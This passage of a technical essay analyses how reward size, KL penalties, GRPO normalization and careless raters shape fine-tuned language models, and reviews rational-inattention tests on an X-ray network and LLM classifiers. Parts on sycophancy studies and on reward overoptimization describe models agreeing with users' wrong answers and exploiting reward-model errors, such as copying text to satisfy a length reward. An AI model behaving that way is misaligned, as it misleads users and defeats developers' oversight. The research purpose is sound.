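| 0.1% | 0.2% | 13% |

A reward gap of 0.1 means that labelers prefer the agreeing response only 52.5% of the time. A gap this small is enough to make a model that agreed once in a hundred times agree more than half the time. At the penalties developers use, the reference model's confidence protects against this change much less than the formula's first factor suggests.

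The direction of the change can also depend on the size of the rewards. When rewards are small relative to β, tuning makes the behavior more common if its average reward is higher. As rewards grow relative to β, the best-scoring responses in each class count for more. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which all agreeing responses earn 1, most correcting ones earn 0 and a few earn a lot. Suppose 10% of the correcting responses earn 3, for an average of 0.3, and the reference model agrees half the time and corrects half the time. With β at 2, tuning raises agreement from 50% to 55%. With β at 0.5, it lowers agreement to 15%, because the few high-reward corrections now receive most of the probability. The log-odds between any two individual responses still move steadily with 1/β, but the total for a class can reverse direction because its members earn different rewards.

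Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, half from a model told to support the user and half from the same model told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

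The two sets of responses may also differ in style. A model instructed to support the user may sound warmer or more assured, and Shapira and colleagues point out that they did not control for length or sentiment. The 30–40% could therefore partly reflect a preference for encouraging language.

They next tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the change in behavior. They split the prompts by that sign, drew N responses from a separate instruction-tuned model, and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others.

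This confirms the direction of the effect but cannot test its size. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every reward gap by ten would not change which responses are selected. Shapira and colleagues' theorem for this case replaces exp(reward/β) with a power of the response's rank. The result is also not very surprising, since the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the responses. Their only evidence from a trained policy is one PPO checkpoint, which was more sycophantic than its starting model on the full set of prompts. A proper test would train policies at several values of β and check whether the log-odds of agreeing shift by $\log(m_1/m_0)$ at each value.

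The same algebra gives a remedy, which is to subtract $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing response wherever this amount is positive. This would keep agreement at the reference level while changing the rest of the optimum as little as possible. For a gap of 0.1, the required penalty is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues have not tried this in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

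### Where size drops out

Some training methods discard the size of the rewards before the optimizer uses them. The original version of GRPO does this when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the result for groups of four responses in which only the last does better than the others.

| Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
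|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 7.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0075 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes nothing, and an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as an advantage of 10. Developers who wanted the model to take extra care with medical questions could not achieve this by raising the reward for correct answers to them. Relative sizes within a group still matter. If a correct answer earns 1 and tidy formatting earns 0.1, correctness counts for ten times as much.

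The division also changes what β means. When a fraction $p$ of responses is correct and a correct answer earns 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After the division, a correct answer is worth 2 units if the model succeeds half the time, but about 10 units if it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty term stays the same, so the effective price of information on very hard and very easy questions is about a fifth of what it is on questions the model gets right half the time. An economist who estimated this price from the model's choices would find that it varied with the question's difficulty.

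When a mix averages several unrelated rewards, their separate shifts partly cancel, so the formula predicts a smaller total shift than for a single reward. For four unrelated rewards of equal strength, the shift should be half as large. But the models that Hamidieh and colleagues trained on mixes with GRPO moved about as far from the reference as those trained on one reward. They had to scale up their predictions by a factor of about 1.3 for one mix of two rewards and 2.0 for one mix of eight. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their PPO runs on learned reward models did not need the correction, since PPO keeps the rewards' relative scale.

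DPO loses information about the size of rewards in a different way, because labelers pick the better response in each pair without recording how much better it is. The strength of a preference can appear only in how often labelers choose one response over the other, when they disagree about the same or similar pairs. If they always prefer the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in log-odds grows, whatever the value of β.

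Optimizers can also reduce the effect of reward scale. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. In a run with no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gradients by ten, and Adam cancels most of the change. Reward size can matter reliably only when the objective includes another term, such as a KL penalty, to weigh it against.

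### Rewards with two values

When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, every correct answer earns the same reward, but the size of that reward can still matter. If a correct answer earns 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* solves for the β that produces a given success rate. To reach 90%, β must be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Because the same β has very different effects on weak and strong models, the paper recommends that developers choose a target success rate and calculate β from it.

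Most developers work far from this range. Under the *Tulu 3* settings, the log-odds of a correct answer should rise by 200. With a reward of 1 instead of 10, they would rise by 20, which is still enough to take the optimal policy from a 1% success rate to about one error in five million attempts. Raising the reward from 1 to 10 would therefore make no measurable difference. A trained model that doesn't seem to respond to the size of its reward may be behaving as the cost model predicts.

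Reward size can have a side effect if the model can't represent the optimum. The paper shows this with strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a string is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it can't make the last token depend on the first. With β at 0.5, it gives the string 000 a probability of 37% and spreads the rest widely. With β at 0.2, nearly all the probability goes to 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by repeating the previous token. With β at 0.1, 000 alone has 97%.

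The tilt would keep the nine correct strings in their original proportions. The restricted policy loses that variety because it is most reliably correct when it repeats one string. Even without the restriction, gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. A larger reward can therefore change which correct answers a model gives, and the test equation has no corresponding effect.

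### When the reward is wrong

So far, "reward" has meant the number the trainer uses. That number is supposed to measure something people care about, but the two can diverge as training goes on. Liu and colleagues describe an early example from work on summarization. As models moved further from their starting point, human labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues measured this pattern under controlled conditions. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score during reinforcement learning roughly followed

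$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises, peaks when $\log d=a/b-1$, and then falls, even while the smaller model's score keeps rising. For best-of-N selection, they found a similar curve with $d$ in place of $\log d$.

A lemma from Shapira and colleagues shows where the peak must come for policies that follow the tilt. As 1/β rises, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward over the tuned policy's responses. Average true quality therefore stops improving when quality and reward are no longer correlated on those responses. A reward model can be accurate on the reference model's responses and still lose this correlation on the tuned policy's responses as 1/β rises.

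If true quality and the learned reward were jointly normal and positively correlated under the reference model, quality would keep rising as β fell. The decline therefore depends on the reward's errors getting worse among the highest-scoring responses. In the length experiment, a simple case, a model can earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at 45 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that summary quality fell as the length reward rose. Their Reddit summarizer had the opposite problem, and its win rate improved when they reduced the penalty below 0.1. The best β depends on how far the reward model remains reliable, not on the policy's preferences.

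Heavy-tailed errors are worse because the tilt may not exist. The formula requires the reference model's average of exp(reward/β) to be finite, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* ensures by assuming that rewards have an upper limit. If instead the chance of a score above $t$ falls only as $1/t^3$, the reference produces a response scoring above a million with probability $10^{-18}$. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its expected reward by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is just 0.034 nats, so even a β of 10,000 would subtract only 340.

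Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward at a tiny KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than it. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves quality. The errors of the open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

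A real reward model scoring responses of limited length has some highest possible score, so an optimum always exists, but it might be an exploit that the reference model hardly ever produces. Hamidieh and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method. The sample they use to forecast a policy may miss a rare response with a huge reward, so the forecast looks reliable but is badly wrong.

### Inattentive raters

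In RLHF, the size of a reward comes from human labelers, who do not always read carefully. If labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of comparisons and click at random on the other 20%, the reward model learns smaller gaps between rewards than it should.

| True reward gap | Careful labelers prefer the better response | Labels show | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
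| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 2.18 |

Large gaps shrink the most, because random clicks keep the better response from winning more than 90% of the time, so no gap can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. Developers could correct a proportional shrinkage of all gaps by standardizing the scores or lowering β, but neither step can restore the difference between a slightly bad answer and a dangerous one. At a β of 0.02, though, the tuned model would avoid both answers. The compression matters more when developers add several rewards together, since the penalty for a serious safety failure may then be too small compared with the reward for a small gain in style.

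Even careful labelers can produce misleading averages. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the labelers' average log-odds of preferring agreement, so rare but overwhelming losses can outweigh many modest wins. For example, if 80% of the agreeing responses beat a correction nine times out of ten and the other 20% win only once in 10,000 comparisons, labelers would prefer agreement in 72% of comparisons, yet agreeing responses would have the lower average reward. They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person may share the prompt's mistake.

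Rational inattention gives a different account of careless labels. Suppose a rater has no idea in advance which of two responses is better, and their utility is the quality of the response they pick minus κ for each nat of information they take in. Under Matějka and McKay's choice rule, the log-odds of picking the better response equal the difference in quality divided by κ. The reward model learns these log-odds as its reward gap, and tuning divides them by β, the developers' penalty. Tuning therefore shifts the model's log-odds by the difference in quality divided by κβ, so nobody could separate κ from β by observing the tuned model alone.

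Inattention can also inflate a reward gap. Suppose a rater earns 1 for each correct label, has a κ of 1, and believes that the longer of two answers is better 75% of the time. As in the earlier matching example, reading is not worth the effort when the prior is above 73.1%, so this rater always picks the longer answer. The rater is only 75% sure, but the labels show a unanimous preference, which no finite reward gap can fit. A model tuned on these labels would learn to write longer answers. Doubling the payment for a correct label would raise the cutoff to 88.1%, and the rater would start reading.

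## Direct tests for costly attention in models' choices

Developers choose β, so the tests so far could compare a tuned model with a known price of information. Economists who study people cannot observe the price, so they test whether someone who pays for attention at some price could have made a given set of choices. Researchers have begun to apply these tests to neural networks, including language models.

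### Two conditions on choices

The tests need data that record both what the chooser did and what was true. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed such an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The two possibilities were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5 points in one version and 40 in another, and each point gave a 1% chance of a cash prize. The table shows how often each combination of answer and truth occurred.

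| | 49 red, reward 5 | 51 red, reward 5 | 49 red, reward 40 | 51 red, reward 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 49 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Answered 51 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Write $P_i(a,s)$ for the share of occasions in decision problem $i$ on which the state is $s$ and the chooser takes action $a$, and $u_i(a,s)$ for the payoff. The first condition, no improving action switches, says that the chooser could not gain by replacing every instance of one action with another. For every action $a$ and alternative $b$,

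$$\sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(b,s)$$

With a reward of 5, participants' answers of 49 earned 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 points on average, counting other answers as zero. Answering 51 on those occasions instead would have earned 0.20 × 5 = 1.00, so the data pass. If a correct 51 had earned 10 points and participants had answered the same way, switching would have earned 2.00 and the data would fail. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin showed in 2015 that choices satisfy this condition exactly when someone with some private information could have made them by updating beliefs correctly and maximizing expected utility.

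The second condition, no improving attention cycles, compares decision problems. Let $V_i(P_j)$ be the most that the chooser could earn in problem $i$ by using the information revealed by the choices in problem $j$:

$$V_i(P_j)=\sum_a\max_b\sum_s P_j(a,s)\,u_i(b,s)$$

For any cycle of problems $1,\dots,n$, with problem $n+1$ standing for problem 1, passing the information around the cycle must not raise total earnings:

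$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(P_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(P_{i+1})$$

We can test the condition without knowing the cost of attention. If the information used in problem $i$ costs $K_i$, a chooser who weighs costs against benefits must have $V_i(P_i)-K_i\ge V_i(P_{i+1})-K_{i+1}$. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels the costs, because each appears once on each side. Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that the two conditions together are also sufficient, meaning that whenever choices satisfy both, some cost function makes them optimal.

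Participants were right 67% of the time when a correct answer was worth 5 points and 71% of the time when it was worth 40. They therefore earned 0.67 × 5 + 0.71 × 40 = 31.75 points on average across the two problems. Swapping the information they used in each problem would have earned them 0.71 × 5 + 0.67 × 40 = 30.35, so the data satisfy the cycle condition. In a symmetric task like this one, that condition only requires that accuracy not fall when the reward rises.

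### Fixed capacity is a stricter theory

A chooser with fixed capacity has a set of feasible ways to learn and picks the best one for each problem, at no cost. Sims's channel with a limited number of bits is an example. Anything the chooser learned in one problem was feasible in the others too, so a stronger inequality must hold for every pair of problems:

$$V_i(P_i)\;\ge\;V_i(P_j)$$

The participants fail this test. They earned 3.35 points in the low-reward problem, but could have earned 3.55 with the attention they gave when 40 points were at stake. If capacity were fixed, accuracy in a symmetric task would be the same at every reward. In the full experiment, accuracy rose from 67% at a reward of 5 points to 71% at 40, 72% at 70 and 75% at 95, and Caplin and colleagues reject fixed capacity (p < 0.01).

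They could not reject it for a task in which people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because people already reach the limit of their eyesight on that task for a small reward. The cycle condition can also fail. Average choices violated it in a shape-recognition experiment with six reward levels.

### A tuned policy could fail the first condition

These conditions come from rational inattention, in which information has a cost but acting on it is free. An important difference is that the fine-tuning objective subtracts a penalty for the action itself.

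Suppose one state has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, a match earns 1, and the default gives each action a probability of 0.5 in both states. With β at 1, the tilt takes the matching action 73% of the time in each state. It takes the action suited to the rarer state on 36.1% of occasions, correctly on 14.6% and wrongly on 21.5%. Always switching from that action to the other would earn more, so the policy violates the first condition, even though it maximizes the penalized objective exactly. The switch would also take the policy further from its default.

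A violation by a tuned model therefore would not refute the test equation, and a pass would support it only weakly. The tilt does satisfy a version of the cycle condition that keeps the chooser's original actions instead of maximizing over $b$, provided the prior, the reference and β are the same across problems.

### A network that reads X-rays

The best-controlled test on a neural network used images rather than language. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) retrained CheXNeXt, a network for detecting diseases in chest X-rays, to detect only pneumonia. The data contained 112,120 X-rays, about 1.3% of them labeled as pneumonia.

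A researcher can set a machine's payoffs directly by changing the training loss. If $a$ is the network's score for the chance of pneumonia and $w$ is the weight on images with pneumonia, the loss was $-w\log a$ for an image with pneumonia and $-(1-w)\log(1-a)$ for one without. The researchers trained networks with $w$ at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99; the network's developers had used a weight close to 0.99. Because training is partly random, the researchers averaged each image's scores from 96 networks that had not trained on it. The experiment took about 1,800 hours of computing.

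The first condition has a simple form here. If the network's information implies a probability $\gamma$ of pneumonia, the score that minimizes expected loss is

$$a=\frac{w\gamma}{w\gamma+(1-w)(1-\gamma)}$$

A weight of $w$ adds $\log(w/(1-w))$ to the log-odds of the network's belief. At a weight of 0.99, an image with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 50%, and a doctor who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The actual scores matched the formula closely at every weight, so the networks pass this test.

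To test for fixed capacity, the researchers converted every network's scores to the best ones for each loss function and compared the average losses. The table shows these losses multiplied by 100.

| Loss function used for scoring | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

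The networks trained at 0.7 had the lowest loss in every row. Under fixed capacity, the networks trained on each row's loss function should have the lowest loss in that row. The differences in loss are below half a percent, but the test rejects fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001.

The cycle condition barely held. Swapping the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 would raise the loss by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵ under the first loss function and lower it by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵ under the second, a net increase of 0.019 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than 1% of either change. When the researchers resampled the data, the condition held in only 53% of the samples. Caplin and colleagues point out that any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three loss functions would have failed, so the test had some power. But costly learning is the null hypothesis, and failing to reject it by so small a margin is weak evidence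 that it is true.

In their interpretation, a lower weight on pneumonia means a higher weight on healthy images, which make up nearly all the data. This raises the total stakes, so the training procedure acts as if more information were worth paying for. They call the price of information a pseudo-cost because it need not match any real use of computing power.

An earlier version of the paper, by Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), suggests that a pseudo-cost might come from code that programmers write to control how much the network learns based on the loss, for instance by lowering the learning rate when progress stalls. The X-ray networks were trained with such a rule, and their training stopped early based on the loss on held-out images.

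A statistical explanation seems at least as plausible. At a weight of 0.99, the 1.3% of images with pneumonia carry 56% of the total weight, compared with 3% at a weight of 0.7. The networks trained on 16 images at a time, so about four batches in five would have contained no pneumonia. Updates dominated by a few rare images are noisy, and that noise alone could make a network learn less.

The experiment is still useful for interpreting fine-tuned models. The chooser is the whole training procedure, as in Ortega's version of the agent reading. The loss had no KL penalty, so if the networks did act as if information were costly, the cost came from the training process, much as early stopping can have an effect similar to setting a value of β.

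### When the payoffs are unknown

Applying the two conditions to a trained language model is harder, because nobody knows what utility to assign to its answers. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) look for any utilities and information costs that satisfy both conditions given the model's observed choices. If they find some, they call the model a rationally inattentive utility maximizer.

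In one application, GPT-4o mini read product reviews and reported whether the reviewer would recommend the product, whether they praised its durability and whether it met their expectations. The eight combinations of answers were the actions, and the states were a good product and a bad one. Each star rating from 1 to 5 counted as a separate environment. In another application, an agent built on Llama sorted posts into six levels of hate speech, and the researchers reconstructed its utilities from 200 pairs of true and assigned levels. The highest utilities were mostly for correct labels, especially for the most toxic posts.

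The method allows a separate utility for every combination of state and action in every environment, plus a cost for each environment. For the product reviews, this gives 5 × (16 + 1) = 85 free parameters, but the data contain only 70 independent probabilities, seven for each state in each environment. If every outcome has a utility of zero and every environment has the same cost, the conditions hold whatever the model does. A classifier that reversed all its labels would pass as easily as the original, because the method could assign it utilities that favor mistakes.

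Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that trivial utilities can satisfy the conditions, so they look for utilities that satisfy them by as wide a margin as possible. But the conditions do not fix a unit of utility, so multiplying every utility and cost by ten also multiplies the margins by ten. A margin therefore means little unless the researcher first limits the size of the utilities. The reconstructed utilities are poor evidence that attention is costly for the model, though they may be a useful summary of its mistakes.

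Their other argument is that self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the tokens in its input, is a special type of rational inattention. The two do resemble each other, because self-attention turns a score $s_j$ for each token into a weight proportional to $e^{s_j}$, and these weights maximize the weighted average score minus the KL divergence from equal weights. But every softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one, has this property, even in an untrained network with random parameters. Standard self-attention also computes a score for every token before it assigns any weights, so a token with almost no weight takes as much computing as one with a large weight.

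### Four commercial classifiers

Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, instead assume the form of cost in Matějka and McKay's model and estimate its size. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 to label 400 online posts, half of them hateful, as hate speech or not. They repeated this at 11 levels of noise, scrambling, replacing, deleting or inserting letters in a share of the words that ranged from 0% to 100%.

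In their model, noise hides the hateful content of a post with a probability that grows with the share of altered words. The classifier then acts like a rationally inattentive agent who earns 1 for a correct label and has an attention cost of κ. Six fitted parameters, one κ for each classifier and two for the noise, reproduce 44 accuracy figures fairly well. The estimates of κ were 0.56 for GPT-3.5, 0.63 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 2.0.

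It is unclear what κ measures beyond accuracy. With no noise and equally common labels, the choice rule sets the log-odds of a correct label to 1/κ, so a classifier that is right more often has a lower κ by definition. GPT-5.2 labeled 88.5% of the unaltered posts correctly, which on its own would imply a κ of 0.49. The fitted κ of 0.63 implies 83%, so the choice rule underpredicts accuracy by more than five percentage points in the simplest case.

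In a second round with 1,000 posts, each classifier's κ varied little across three kinds of noise, which Zhao and Abdi interpret as a sign of a stable strategy. κ was less stable between the two rounds. For the same kind of noise, GPT-5.2's estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.35, and it replaced GPT-3.5 as the classifier with the lowest cost. The researchers had also noticed that after a model found one hateful post in a batch, it was more likely to flag the others. To reduce this effect, they gave all posts in a batch the same true label, but then one obvious post can reveal the label of the rest.

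They tested the first condition and found no significant violation in any of the four classifiers. This test is easy to pass. Even a list of banned words that flagged 60% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones would pass it. They did not test the cycle condition, which compares problems with different payoffs, because their payoffs never changed. Their model therefore assumes costly attention, and their data could not have contradicted that assumption.

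### Payoffs in a prompt

Experimenters can vary the payoffs by stating them in the prompt, for example by telling a model that a correct label is worth $1 or $100. Human participants in such experiments receive real money, but a language model only receives text stating the amount, which has no direct connection to its training rewards.

The reference model can read the same text. Write $\ell_\pi(x)$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for the tuned and reference log-odds of one answer over another on prompt $x$, and $\Delta r(x)$ for the reward gap. If the prompt changes from $x$ to $x'$, the test equation gives

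$$\ell_\pi(x')-\ell_\pi(x)=\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\frac{\Delta r(x')-\Delta r(x)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer 50% of the time at low stakes and 60% of the time at high stakes, because people write that way. Training multiplies the odds of a careful answer by the same factor in both cases. If the tuned model gives careful answers 80% of the time at low stakes, it should give them about 86% of the time at high stakes. This difference would come entirely from the reference model, even though the tuned model would appear to weigh the stakes.

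Training could add its own effect if the reward model favored careful answers more strongly when a prompt mentioned higher stakes. Even a small difference could matter, because at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an increase of 0.02 in the reward gap adds 1 to the log-odds of a careful answer. Before attributing a response to stated payoffs to the cost of information, a researcher therefore needs to make at least two comparisons, by running the reference model on the same prompts and by scoring the answers to each prompt with the reward model.

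### Risk attitudes in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how models respond to financial payoffs described in a prompt. Each prompt offered two portfolios, labeled A and B, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to choose one with a single token. The study covered seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all answering without a chain of reasoning.

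For the open-weight models, the researchers read the logits of the two labels and treat them as utilities, because sampling a token from a softmax is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each logit and picking the largest. This equivalence holds for any softmax, so the experiments address separately whether one stable utility function explains the logits across many prompts.

Their utility function is $\mu-bR$, where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent and $R$ is the variance plus $\mu^2$. A positive $b$ means risk aversion. A second number, $k$, converts utility into logits:

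$$\text{logit gap}=k\,(\Delta\mu-b\,\Delta R)$$

They estimated both numbers from 680 pairs of portfolios for each open-weight model and 400 for each closed one. They presented every pair twice, with the labels swapped, to correct for any preference for a label. All twelve models were risk averse, with $b$ ranging from 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. For the open-weight models, the equation explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps.

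Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. According to the estimates, Qwen 3 would choose the riskier portfolio 67% of the time and Ministral 3 would choose it 38% of the time, so a customer's savings could depend on which company's model gave the advice.

An agent with free and perfect information can still be risk averse, so risk aversion is not evidence of costly attention. The estimates also do not show whether a model's risk aversion comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning, because finding that out would require comparing successive checkpoints of one model.

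Buchanan and Foster also deliberately changed a model's risk attitude. They computed target logit gaps from a chosen $b$ and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to match them by minimizing the squared difference. On new pairs of portfolios, the model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated $b$ of 0.000087, and the one with a target of 0.0045 had 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. With the standard errors they report, both fall just outside, though by too little to matter in practice. They also call the second target more risk averse, but it is about half of Llama's original 0.009, so both versions became more tolerant of risk.

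The researchers used supervised training, giving the model the right log-odds for each pair, with no reward to maximize and no reference policy in the preference objective. The result shows that a language model can represent such a choice rule and apply it to new cases, but not that RLHF would produce the log-odds that the tilt predicts.

### Irrelevant options

All twelve models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings rarely formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But when both options were the same portfolio, many models nearly always chose one label over the other.

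The models also failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk, then checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. Their index is 1 if the odds do not change. It ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama, equivalent to a change in the odds of about 17%, down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Supervised tuning did not reliably raise the index. Llama's rose to 0.948 with the first target but fell to 0.800 with the second.

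This need not contradict the tilt, which preserves the reference model's odds between two equally rewarded responses to the same prompt. Adding a third portfolio creates a new prompt, on which the reference model may have different odds.

Suppose the reference model favors A over B by 2 to 1, and by 6 to 1 when a third option is added. If training multiplies the odds by 1/2 in both cases, the tuned model's odds triple from even to 3 to 1. This violates independence, but the tilt still holds exactly. The tilt would fail only if the tuned model's odds changed by a different factor from the reference model's while the reward gap stayed the same. Testing this requires showing both menus to the reference model and the reward model. The same applies to a preference for the label A, which the tuned model may have inherited from the reference model.

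### A regression that could decide

A more decisive experiment would check the test equation at several values of β. It would start from one reference policy and one reward model and train policies that differ only in β. For each pair of responses, the researcher then estimates

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)}=c_0+c_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+c_2\,\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}+\text{error}$$

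If the penalty determines the result, $c_1$ and $c_2$ should both be 1 at every β, and $c_0$ should be 0. The other accounts predict different coefficients.

| Account | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized objective at its optimum | 1 | 1 at every β | none |
| Mirror ascent, stopped before the penalty matters | 1 | proportional to β | $c_2$ grows |
| Ordinary gradient without a penalty | often above 1 | no single value fits all pairs | the shift keeps growing |

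In the second row, the number of steps determines the shift in log-odds. If an extra unit of reward adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the value of β, $c_2$ will be 1 when β is 0.5 but only 0.2 when β is 0.1. A single checkpoint could therefore match the cost model by chance, so several values of β are essential.

Some of the design addresses problems in the earlier experiments. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β can end at different distances from the reference, so each β needs several random seeds. The researcher should save checkpoints throughout training and continue until the shifts level off, which takes longer at a small β. One set of runs should have no penalty. The regression must use the rewards the optimizer received, after any standardization, and the researcher should turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

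The choice of responses also matters, because an instruction-tuned reference already favors good answers. Its log-odds will therefore correlate with the reward gap, and the regression may be unable to separate their effects. Buchanan and Foster had a similar problem with return and risk, and selected their portfolio pairs to reduce the correlation. The researcher could likewise include pairs in which the reference prefers the worse response. Reward gaps should be small enough that neither response's probability falls close to zero. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 shifts the log-odds by 3, which is easy to measure, whereas a gap of 3 would shift them by 30.

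Choices among labeled options are the easiest to start with, because each label's probability can be read from a single token. Longer responses would then show whether the result extends to ordinary text. Most of the prompts should be ones that were not used in tuning.

A control run could double both the rewards and β. This doubles the whole objective, so the optimum stays the same, and any change in the policy beyond the usual variation between seeds must come from the optimizer.

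The same checkpoints allow a simpler check in the spirit of the X-ray experiment. Let $R_i$ be the expected reward of the policy trained at $\beta_i$, and $K_i$ its KL divergence from the reference. Each policy should do at least as well on its own objective as any of the others:

$$R_i-\beta_iK_i\;\ge\;R_j-\beta_iK_j$$

In the running example, training at a β of 0.5 gives an expected reward of 0.451 and a divergence of 0.41 nats, and training at 0.25 gives 0.858 and 1.58 nats. A policy's score is its expected reward minus β times its divergence. At a β of 0.5, the first policy scores 0.247 and the second 0.067, while at 0.25 the second scores 0.46 and the first 0.35. When each policy scores at least as high as the other at its own β, adding the two inequalities shows that the policy with the larger β cannot be further from the reference. Caplin and colleagues had to ask whether some unknown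 cost could explain their networks, but here the cost is known, so a policy that scores lower than another on its own training objective has not reached the optimum.

Liu and colleagues retrained summarizers at several values of β, which gives nearly the set of models the regression needs, but they compared win rates rather than log-odds. The regression could not distinguish the agent interpretation from the Bayesian one, but it would show whether the quantitative predictions of either are accurate. Repeating it on prompts with stated payoffs or an irrelevant third option would show how much of a tuned model's apparent economic behavior was already in its reference model.
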